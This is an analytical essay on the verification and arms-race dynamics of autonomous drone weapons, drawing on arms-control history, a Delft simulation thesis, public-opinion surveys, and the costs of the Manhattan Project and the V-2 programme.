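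Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would learn of any being built. The powers reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because an aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain refused them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that if inspectors revealed this "bareness of the cupboard", as a minister called it, France would stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany.

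A restrained state has a problem similar to Britain's. The northern state may want to prove that it has no autonomous drones, because visible restraint could reassure a frightened neighbour. But the same proof would show a greedy neighbour that nothing stands in its way.

The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but later agreed to limit them in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which could monitor missiles in fixed silos without inspections. Satellites could not keep track of the intermediate-range missiles that the two sides later banned, because these were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections, with a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted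 one without revealing how the permitted one worked.

This record fits the theory, but how severe the trade-off was in each case depended largely on what officials believed. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections after they decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also say that inspections would endanger its secrets.

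### Sorting weapons by their civilian uses

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. To find out which, Vaynman and Volpe (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023) studied 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform, from rifles and torpedoes to cyber weapons. They split some into periods because the technology had changed, which gave them 29 cases.

Coders rated each case high or low on two qualities. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, are made differently or are deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on how many jobs the technology does and how cheap each unit is. Inspectors have to look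 harder when distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets in the process if integration is high.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships, artillery and drones before 2006 |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology and rockets before 1970 | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones since 2006 |

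Vaynman and Volpe expected the top-left group to be the easiest to limit, and the superpowers agreed to limit both cases in it. In the top-right group, states often reached agreements but avoided intrusive inspections by relying on their own intelligence or restricting where inspectors could go. In the bottom-left group, they sometimes accepted thorough inspections. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone", because states need thorough inspections but cannot safely allow them. The only arms control treaty in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

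Military and civilian long-range rockets became easier to tell apart during the 1960s. Early in the decade, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so American analysts could find the sites but not always tell what they were for. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States then stopped asking for inspections. This separation is one explanation for SALT I, and better satellites are another. Both probably helped, but they came at about the same time, so the case cannot show how much each contributed.

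Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is expensive, has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's tanks. When West Germany discussed inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, it worried that the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear plants but did not mention any wider military danger.

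Drones moved in the opposite direction from rockets, as civilian and military models came to share parts, factories and tasks. From 1982 to 2006, nearly all drones belonged to armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a large drone such as the Predator needed bases and data links that no civilian had. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. By 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. Existing controls covered a shrinking share of drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which had restricted exports of large drones since 1987, applied to only 7 percent of drone systems by 2012.

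This classification warrants caution because the coding rules require researchers to judge which attributes matter most in each case. Two careful coders could therefore disagree, particularly about a category as broad as drones. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some advanced military drones still had no civilian equivalent after 2006, but they give the whole category one rating. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of their theory, because its lack of verification made it a weak treaty. If a treaty and the absence of a treaty can both support the theory, the dead zone is harder to disprove. States may also have refused to limit drones mainly because drones are useful, which would explain the lack of limits equally well.

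The study's coding stops in 2020, but the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in 2025 fit its low rating for distinguishability, which is how easily a military drone can be told from a civilian one. The V2U and the Harpy have no civilian use, so an agreement that covered only such purpose-built weapons might escape the dead zone. Even then, a ban on autonomous weapons would require telling a military drone that chooses its own targets from one that waits for an operator, which the study does not measure. The Altius could be either, depending on its software.

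### What a restrained state could still check

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Scharre and Lamberth are less pessimistic. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they study arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties to work out when it succeeds. States first have to want a limit, which depends on the weapon's military value compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. For the limit to work, they also need a clear line, the ability to respect it in wartime and some way of seeing whether others do. It helps if only a few governments have to agree.

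Cheap autonomous drones do badly on most of these criteria because they are useful, their software can't be seen from outside, and many states can build them. But CNAS also finds that agreements can work without formal inspections if each side can observe enough on its own to judge whether the other is complying. It considers a ban on all military AI impractical and recommends looking for narrower limits.

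States could restrict how they use autonomous weapons, for example by forbidding attacks on people. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating behaviour when states cannot check possession. The northern state would then learn of a violation only after an attack, and perhaps not even then, because the wreckage of a drone might not show whether a person had approved its target. It would learn nothing about how many drones its neighbour had in storage. Earlier rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others also collapsed in wartime. Complete bans have a better record than such partial limits, according to CNAS.

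States could instead ban something that outsiders can see. For states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people, CNAS suggests banning all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. The northern state could treat any armed small drone in an exercise or at the front as a violation without examining its code. It still would not know how many civilian drones its neighbour could arm within a week.

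A ban that covered remotely controlled drones as well as autonomous ones would be a large sacrifice for both states, because remotely controlled drones do much of the killing in Ukraine. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice in the interwar period. The great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that might have harmed their economies too much. Limits on a drone's size, range or payload would be a smaller sacrifice for each state, but they would not cover the smallest and cheapest weapons.

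Limits on deployment would be easier to accept. The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel let inspectors check weapons in certain zones without opening up the rest of either country. The northern and southern states could keep armed drones out of a strip along their border, or agree on how autonomous patrol boats should behave near other vessels. The second option is closer to an example that CNAS gives. The northern state would learn whether its neighbour was moving drones into position for a surprise attack, but not how many were in warehouses further back, and a lorry could bring small drones forward overnight. Even a short warning is useful to a state that can quickly arm itself.

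None of these options would show what the software does, so the northern state would need inspectors with access to the code. They could confirm that the drones they examined required an operator's approval, but CNAS points out that the southern state could install different software as soon as they left. Changing the code on a thousand drones is far easier than building a thousand missiles. Devices that monitor the software continuously might help, or the permitted functions might be built into the hardware. But a harmless update on the eve of a conflict could set off a monitoring device and look like preparation for an attack. The code might also reveal what kinds of camouflage fool the drone, which is another case of the transparency-security trade-off.

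Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying limits on military AI with using a sensor to verify the 1987 missile treaty. The sensor measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They write that AI has no equivalent test that experts on all sides would accept. Their main concern is whether advanced models would escalate a conflict, which is harder to test than whether a drone needs an operator's approval. A test for operator approval might be possible, but its result would still have to hold after the next software update.

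Much recent work on verification concerns the computers that train AI. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring how much computing power armed forces use to develop AI, on the assumption that more computing means more danger. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Large data centres are easy to find and use a lot of electricity, so such an agreement could give each country some warning of the other's progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that keeping chips, algorithms and data from spreading can make states more confident that others are following the rules.

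The northern state could use this to find out whether its neighbour was training a very large model, but would learn little about small drones, whose image-recognition software needs far less computing power and whose chips are already in civilian cameras. Better monitoring can also increase the fear of spying. Daley warns that AI tools can extract military and commercial secrets from data that a state hands over only to prove compliance. The inspected state then restricts the data, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows again. He proposes that monitoring systems separate the proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. He does not claim that anyone has shown this can work against a hostile government.

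Even with good instruments, governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments, Daley writes, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. States negotiating over autonomous weapons could make the same compromise and limit only large weapons, leaving out the cheap drones that are hardest to check.

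## A simulated race and survey experiments

In *Modelling a race for autonomy*, a master's thesis for Delft University of Technology written at the Dutch research institute TNO, Laura Wilmes (2023) simulated what would happen if the two states solved the problem of verification and each kept to a limit on how autonomous its weapons could be. She concluded that such a limit would favour the state with laxer rules on human control, but her figures support this much less clearly than her text does.

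### Two unequal states

The simulation follows two fictitious states for 30 years, one of which requires more human control over autonomous systems. This stricter state is richer, with a GDP of $2 trillion to $20 trillion, against $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion for the laxer state. Its GDP grows by 1 to 7 percent a year, while the laxer state's grows by 5 to 10 percent. The stricter state also starts with better technology and more autonomous systems (1,000 to 5,000, against 100 to 1,500). These systems are drones and ground robots of all kinds, including ones for reconnaissance, and they become more autonomous as AI improves.

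Each state estimates how many systems the other has, and can be wrong by up to 25 percent either way. It then sets the lead it wants, which is larger if its rival has better systems or larger forces of other kinds. If it has too few systems to reach that lead, it orders more, and if its budget for them runs out, it raises defence spending. Wilmes adapted this mechanism from a 1980s computer version of Richardson's equations and interviewed Dutch defence specialists about the details.

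The model represents human control through staffing. The stricter state needs between 0.5 and 10 operators for each system, and the laxer one needs between 0.01 and 2. Both need fewer as their systems become more autonomous. The stricter state also trains its staff for longer and pays them more.

Wilmes could only estimate most of these quantities, so she gave each one a range and ran the model 5,000 times with different combinations. She counted a race whenever either state's defence spending as a share of GDP rose by more than 50 percent in five years. A state whose economy grew by 5 percent a year would have to raise its actual spending by about 14 percent a year to qualify. That threshold is higher than Wallace's 10 percent, but her test is looser in another respect, because one state arming alone counts as a race.

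About 40 percent of the runs became races. Both states raced in 79 percent of these, the stricter state alone in about 9 percent, and the laxer state alone in about 13 percent. If an arms race needs two participants, only about 32 percent of all runs produced one.

Wilmes determined the winner by multiplying the number of systems each state had after 30 years by their average effectiveness. The stricter state won half of the runs without a race but only 22 percent of the two-sided races. The model contains no wars or disputed land, so losing means ending up with the weaker fleet.

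The simulation gives every value in a range the same weight, however unlikely the value is, so the 40 percent depends on the ranges and none of these percentages is a forecast. In about two-thirds of the races, at least one state ended up spending more than 46 percent of its GDP on defence, which the thesis warns against taking as realistic. Without those runs, only about one run in six would count as a race.

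The comparison between runs is more useful than the totals. Races were most likely when both states reacted quickly. Each state took between 0.7 and 2 years to change the margin of superiority it wanted, and in the races both were faster than average. Wilmes used an algorithm to search for combinations of settings that led to races. It identified a combination of quick reactions by both states, a small military in the laxer state, and a slight tendency for that state to overestimate its rival. This combination covered only a quarter of the races, so she also compared the average settings of runs with and without a race. Quick reactions stood out again, as did fast progress in AI by the laxer state.

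A typical race began when the laxer state bought systems to close the gap in numbers. Its fleet could improve faster because it was buying the latest technology, while the stricter state still had a large stock of older systems, according to *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), a shorter version for a NATO journal. Once the laxer state came close in quality, the stricter state began to buy heavily too. If the laxer state could not build good systems, the stricter one tended to ignore its build-up.

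This gives some support for waiting before responding to a rival's purchases, which is easier when the weapons can be bought quickly. But the model takes the speed of reaction as given, so it cannot show what would persuade a nervous government to slow down.

### A cap on autonomy

Wilmes then tried limits that both states obeyed. She used a ten-level scale on which a machine at level 5 proposes an action and carries it out once a person approves. A cap at level 5 is therefore close to a ban on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't limit how many less autonomous weapons each state can own.

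She tested three versions of the cap, with 1,000 runs for each. In the first, the cap applied from the start. In the second, it began in year 15, and states that had already passed level 5 had to come back down. In the third, it began as soon as either state passed level 5. In one run, it did not take effect until year 24, when the available AI could already support level 7, and the systems in service took further years to reflect the change.

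According to the thesis, a cap moves the competition from quality to numbers. In the model, a state can feel secure with fewer systems than its rival if its own are better. Under a cap, neither state can pull ahead by making its systems more autonomous, so a worried state buys more of them instead.

That suits the laxer state, because each extra system costs it less. At the midpoints of the thesis's ranges, and before any savings from autonomy, the stricter state needs about 7.8 operators and maintainers per system, at $150,000 each, while the laxer state needs 3.5, at $55,000 each. Staffing one system therefore costs about $1.2 million in the stricter state and $190,000 in the laxer one. A cap also stops either state from replacing more of its operators with software. Since each state reacts to the size of the other's personnel as well as its fleet, some of the arming under a cap is competition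 to recruit more people.

According to the text of the thesis, the stricter state won only about a third of the runs with a cap, but the results table suggests otherwise. The first three columns of figures below come from the thesis. The last column combines them, weighting the two win rates by how often races occurred.

| Policy | Runs that became races | Stricter state wins, if a race | Stricter state wins, if no race | Stricter state wins, all runs |
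|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once either state passes level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Deny rival parts and skilled staff | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| Deny rival money | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| Deny rival all three | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The stricter state won about 40 percent of runs without a cap and 36 to 40 percent with one, so the caps made little difference to its chances. The figure of a third seems to come from averaging its win rates in races and in peaceful runs as if both were equally common. For the cap in year 15, the rates are 15 and 50 percent, which average to 33. The same method gives 37 percent for no policy.

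Wilmes is also inconsistent about whether caps lead to more races or fewer, writing in one passage that there are always around 30 percent fewer but trying in others to explain why there are more. The table shows 20 to 40 percent fewer races under every cap. Wilmes and van Waas report that races fell from 40 percent of runs to 29 percent, which is about the average for the three caps. They still write that taking away competition in quality "exacerbates arms races". The remaining races might have been more intense, but there were fewer of them.

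The caps most clearly affected who won the races that still happened. The stricter state won 24 percent of races without a cap and 10 to 15 percent with one. A cap may favour the laxer state, as the thesis argues, or it may mostly have prevented races that the stricter state would have won. Separating these explanations would require comparing runs with identical settings, with and without the cap. In either case, races that the stricter state lost became less common, falling from about 30 percent of all runs without a cap to 22 to 29 percent with one.

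### Holding the rival back instead

The last three rows of the table cover a different policy, in which the stricter state obstructs its rival instead of limiting itself. It cuts off the rival's money for new systems when the rival's fleet matches its own in number. When the rival catches up in quality, the state cuts off the rival's supply of skilled staff and critical parts, such as chips and sensors.

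Doing all of this reduced races from 40 percent of runs to 10 percent, and the stricter state won 85 percent of all runs. Cutting off money accounted for most of the effect. Denying parts and staff had a small effect on its own, because the rival could still buy large numbers of inferior systems. (The text of the thesis reports 30 percent fewer races under this policy, but a fall from 40 percent of runs to 35 is a reduction of only about an eighth.) When the laxer state used the same methods in return, races disappeared, and the stricter state won 97 percent of runs.

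The success against races follows partly from defining a race as a rapid rise in defence spending, since a state without access to money for new weapons has less to spend. The model also assumes that every attempt at obstruction works, costs nothing and provokes no crisis. Wilmes writes that these attempts might include using disinformation to turn the rival's public against "killer robots", imposing trade embargoes, and luring away or even killing scientists. A government that discovered a rival had killed its scientists would probably not respond by arming less. Goods also get through embargoes. The thesis mentions Dutch chips found in Iranian drones that Russia used against Ukraine. The supply of civilian parts for small drones would be even harder to cut off.

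### How one-sided restraint enters the model

Both states obey the caps, so in the simulation neither state gives up a weapon while its rival keeps it. The only one-sided restraint is the number of operators the stricter state requires. This number was generally higher than usual in the runs the laxer state won, and Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a state at such a disadvantage might have to reconsider its standards.

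But the disadvantage is only partly due to those standards. Even if the stricter state needed no more operators than its rival, its higher pay would bring the cost of staffing one system to about $530,000 at the midpoint of the ranges, compared with $190,000 for its rival. Keeping people in control also brings no benefits in the model. An operator who stops a drone from attacking the wrong convoy adds nothing to the state's score, so a looser rule will nearly always look better.

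If the model were altered so that the stricter state kept no autonomous systems, the laxer state would probably build fewer, because it sets its target based on how many its rival has. This would not be evidence that restraint reassures rivals, because the model, like Richardson's equations, leaves out the temptation to exploit an unarmed neighbour.

The model is also of little help in judging the effect of low prices, because Wilmes varied wages, training costs and the share of the budget that goes to autonomous systems, but not the price of a system. She left out diplomacy, trade between the two states and the influence of third countries. Her interviewees all worked in the Netherlands and had ties to defence, and she notes that people from peace organisations might have described the threat differently. The model is most useful for the question it raises about staffing, since paying people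 to approve every attack is cheap for a hundred drones but may not be for a hundred thousand.

### Does public opposition survive a rival's build-up?

In the simulation, little except cost stops a state from arming. In a real country, voters who dislike autonomous weapons might also restrain the government. This could sustain one-sided restraint only if voters still disliked the weapons after learning that a rival was building them.

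The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed fully autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger among people with military ties than among the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops (Carpenter, 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*).

Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm this opposition was. He compared people who received no extra information with people who read about some advantage or circumstance, such as that the weapons were, or were not, more effective than the alternatives. The respondents were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit rather than representative. Without extra information, most opposed the weapons, as in Carpenter's survey. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz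 concluded that opposition depends on context.

Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The dispute was partly legal. Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", which the Martens Clause in the laws of war treats as a standard where no specific rule applies. Carpenter thought that researchers who want to measure conscience should not prompt people with reasons to set it aside. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was testing what happens when people hear the arguments politicians would use, not trying to measure conscience. He added that most people know little about these weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion. He also acknowledged that he had not included a version in which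 the weapons were worse than the alternatives, though he expected that it would increase opposition.

Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think is right, but Horowitz's is more relevant to arms races, because a government that wants to drop its restraint will give reasons, and a rival's programme is an obvious one.

Two American polls have asked about this reason directly. In an earlier survey of internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 percent said AI technologies should be developed for warfare and 39 percent said they should not. Support rose to 45 percent and opposition fell to 25 percent when the question supposed that adversaries were already developing them. The share who were unsure hardly changed, so on balance the added support came from people who would otherwise have been opposed.

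In the second, more recent poll, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 percent supported the development of AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support rose by 13 points, to 25 percent. Gallup describes support as conditional on other nations developing the weapons first.

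Support rose by 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other, and in Gallup's poll the rise turned a minority into a majority. But both polls asked about AI in weapons or warfare generally, and many such weapons leave the decision to attack to a person. Respondents who see a question repeated with a rival added may also guess that the pollster expects a different answer. Some respondents probably assumed from the start that China was building these weapons. If so, the increase understates the effect of finding out.

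An experiment avoids the problem of repetition by giving different information to different people. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 people in the United States, did this for lethal autonomous weapons. People became more supportive after reading that rivals were already developing them, which fits the polls, but also after reading that allies were. An ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so fear cannot easily explain the whole effect. Some respondents may have worried about being left behind, or may have decided that a weapon was acceptable if countries they respected were building it.

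Learning that other countries were competing did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can evidently want their country to build a weapon that others are building and still want everyone to stop. Wanting both would make sense in either the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. To find out which game people have in mind, researchers would have to tell them that a rival had given up the weapon.

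CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, found a similar mixture of views when it surveyed Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies who used the weapons could gain the upper hand if the United States limited itself and its allies. But 74 to 81 percent found the arguments for a treaty convincing, including the risk that the weapons would get out of control, so many respondents must have found both sides persuasive.

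### Which objections are likely to last

A rival's programme will sway some opponents of autonomous weapons more than others. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two surveys of Americans to separate objections to the weapons themselves from objections to their possible effects. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians. People who object because of the effects must also consider the risk of losing a war to a rival that has the weapons. People who think it wrong for any machine to decide to kill have no obvious reason to change their minds because a foreign machine might do it too.

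In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment on support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. As Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* explains, they varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but the type of opponent made no significant difference. This does not contradict the American results, because the experiment did not vary whether the opponent had the weapons too. It does suggest that facing a hostile state is not enough by itself to make people accept the weapons.

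Opposition to full autonomy is also widespread outside the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Finland and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. This last use had the least support in every country.

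People who thought military force was sometimes necessary were more supportive of the six uses overall, as were Europeans who distrusted Russia. This fits the idea that threats weaken opposition, but the survey did not vary the threat, so it cannot show that distrust caused the support. People who favour a strong military may be more likely both to distrust Russia and to like new weapons. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

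Officers and AI researchers have more say over these weapons than most voters do, but there is less evidence about their views. Carpenter's finding about active-duty troops predates the drone war in Ukraine and concerns the weapons in general rather than a rival's use of them. A soldier who objects to handing decisions to a machine might object less after facing one. An AI researcher's signature on the 2015 open letter does not show whether they would still refuse to work on the weapon once China had it.

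### From opinion to policy

In all the experiments and polls about competition, respondents are in the position of the northern state after its neighbour has started to build. Their answers suggest that restraint becomes less popular once a rival arms, which bears on whether it lasts. They do not show whether the restraint encouraged the rival to arm. To test that more directly, researchers could tell people in China that the United States had given up autonomous weapons, and ask whether China should build more of them, fewer or the same number.

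Even then, the answers would come from citizens rather than from the officials who sign the contracts. Jungherr and colleagues note that they did not observe how governments, armed forces or companies turn public attitudes into policy. In the four-country experiment, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than the others did, but China's leaders do not have to win their votes. An elected government has more reason to care about public opinion, though it may still ignore a view that sways few votes. The surveys also asked people whether they approved without asking them to give anything up, so a majority for building the weapons might shrink if the question mentioned higher taxes.

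Public opinion can also follow policy. Horowitz argues that leaders shape attitudes on such issues because they know more than the public does. Voters react to what they hear about a rival's programme, which may be inaccurate. If the southern state hides its drones well, the northern public has no reason to change its mind. A northern government that wants drones can also exaggerate what its neighbour has. Wilmes recalls the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when John F. Kennedy told Americans that they had fallen behind the Soviet Union in ballistic missiles, although the United States was ahead.

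## What nuclear weapons and rockets cost to acquire

A government that fears its rival is ahead has to consider what catching up would cost. The atomic bomb and the V-2, the long-range rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, each required a vast industrial programme. Both programmes are well documented, so their costs provide a standard for judging whether a newer weapon is cheap.

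Comparing these costs in modern money is difficult because the result depends on how old prices are converted. Deborah Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost of the American bomb programme at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts $1.83 billion because he stops in August 1945, but converts this to about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Prices rose by about an eighth between 2008 and 2016, so most of the gap comes from the conversion method.

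A programme's share of national output is a better guide to what a state sacrificed. Its share of the workforce also helps, because budgets can undercount labour, especially forced labour. Neither measure separates the entry cost from the matching cost. A first bomb might account for most of what a state ever spends on nuclear weapons, or much more spending might follow.

### The Manhattan Project

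The United States had a working bomb six and a half years after a German chemist discovered fission in December 1938. For about three of those years, a badly run committee oversaw the American work, and total spending was only $15 million. In September 1942 the government gave the project top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. By Ord's count, it spent $1.8 billion over the next three years, more than a hundred times the earlier total. Stine reports an original estimate of $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost.

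Ord's summary puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project at about 0.05 percent of GDP, but his detailed section gives 0.4 percent. The larger figure is right. By his own numbers, the project cost about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP, and 51 percent of the money was spent in 1944, which makes 0.38 percent for that year. Stine also arrives at 0.4 percent. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, or one in every five hundred American workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on it at some point.

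The Manhattan Project was affordable for a country already at war. It cost as much as nine days of American war spending and a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

Most of the money went on separating uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the rest of the uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight, and their atoms differ in weight by little more than 1 percent. The main plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier made so little difference that the gas had to pass through thousands of them. Construction took 89 percent of this plant's cost, so most of the money was spent before it had enriched any uranium. A second plant separated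 the atoms with electromagnets, which worked well even at high purity but cost more per unit of enrichment.

In Ord's breakdown, the uranium separation plants took about 51 percent of the budget. He attributes about 60 percent to separating uranium, but that is the share of the entire Oak Ridge site, including a test reactor and other expenses. Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium for the other type of bomb, took 20 percent. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed both bombs, took only 4 percent.

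These sums overstate what a first bomb had to cost. The Americans were in a hurry, so they paid for several methods at once in case some failed. The plutonium bomb cost about a third as much as the uranium bomb, and its production line yielded more weapons. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed working centrifuges, which separate uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Later entrants also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, so they did not risk spending a fortune on an idea that might never work.

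Building the bomb required scientists as well as money. Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part in the American project, by one estimate that Ord quotes, and no country could have trained many more during the war. Mistakes also caused serious setbacks. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

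### The V-2

The German army's work on large rockets began with four men at a proving ground near Berlin. Walter Dornberger, who led the programme, writes in *The German V-2* (1963) that by 1943 almost 17,000 people worked at Peenemünde, its research centre on the Baltic coast. The army spent 300 million marks building and running the site. The first fully successful flight came in October 1942, and the first attack almost two years later.

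Published estimates of the V-2 programme's total cost range from about half a billion to two billion wartime dollars. The higher figure would make it about as expensive as the atomic bomb, but the lower one fits better with what is known about the costs of individual parts of the programme. *Vergeltungswaffe 2*, a page on a private website, gives a production run of 5,940 rockets at 119,600 marks each, or about 710 million marks. Adding Dornberger's figure of 300 million for Peenemünde brings the total to about a billion marks, or $400 million at the official prewar rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar.

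That total may leave out a production plant at Peenemünde. Michael Neufeld explains in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* that the army committed hundreds of millions of marks to the plant before the missile had flown. Including it might bring the total to $500 million or $600 million. Launch sites, fuel and crews would add more, but probably not enough to reach $2 billion.

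Some of the spread may come from confusing marks with dollars. Dornberger's article prices a rocket at about $38,000, but his earlier book, as quoted in ckalitin's blog post *v2 combat effectivemess* (2026), prices it at 38,000 marks, or about $15,000. The same mistake could have inflated the estimate for the whole programme, since two billion marks would be $800 million at the official rate, or $500 million at four marks to the dollar. Estimates may also differ in whether they include Germany's other missiles.

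Half a billion dollars is about a quarter of what the bomb cost. But Germany's economy was much smaller than America's, so the two programmes may have been similar burdens.

Prices in marks also leave out much of the labour that went into the rocket. From 1943 the programme used concentration camp prisoners, many of them in tunnels near Nordhausen. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoner deaths to the V-2, about twice as many as the rocket killed when it landed. Forced labour affected prices well beyond the rocket factories. The Reich had seven million foreign workers in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020).

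Each of the roughly 3,200 V-2 rockets fired in combat carried less than a ton of explosive and, if the programme cost half a billion dollars, cost about $156,000. Dornberger thought the rocket was a bargain. He compared a price of $38,000, which leaves out development, with $1.25 million for a bomber, and wrote that in 1940 and 1941 a German bomber could fly over England no more than three times before it was shot down. His price for the bomber looks far too high, since the United States paid roughly $200,000 for a B-17 in 1944.

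Neufeld calls the V-2 "an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on an enemy city". According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that V-weapons production in 1944 and 1945 cost Germany the equivalent of 24,000 fighters. German factories were then making 36,000 aircraft of all kinds a year.

The survey's figure includes the V-1, an early cruise missile. A V-2 cost at least ten times as much to make, according to Neufeld in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, and Germany launched about 22,000 V-1s but only about 3,000 V-2s. The Allies put a great deal of effort into stopping the cheaper V-1 because British guns and fighters could shoot it down. They diverted less to stopping the V-2 because they had no defence against it in flight.

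### The gap in the Versailles treaty

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's artillery but did not mention rockets. Dornberger writes that the army was looking for a superior weapon that the treaty did not prohibit. Britain's official war history gives a similar account in a chapter called *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*. German ordnance officers hoped rockets would make up for the shortage of guns caused by the treaty and give Germany a lead over its rivals. If these accounts are right, the limit on artillery encouraged Germany to develop a new weapon.

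Neufeld disagrees. In the National WWII Museum interview, he calls the treaty's silence on rockets "unimportant" and the belief that it mattered a myth, though he accepts that the treaty greatly hampered the army. His article on the V-2 emphasises the ambitions of Karl Becker, the artillery officer who started the programme. Becker had worked on the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from eighty miles away in 1918, and wanted a weapon with more range and a much larger payload. Army leaders came to share his belief that such a missile would do great psychological damage. The Nazis rearmed with little regard for cost after they took power.

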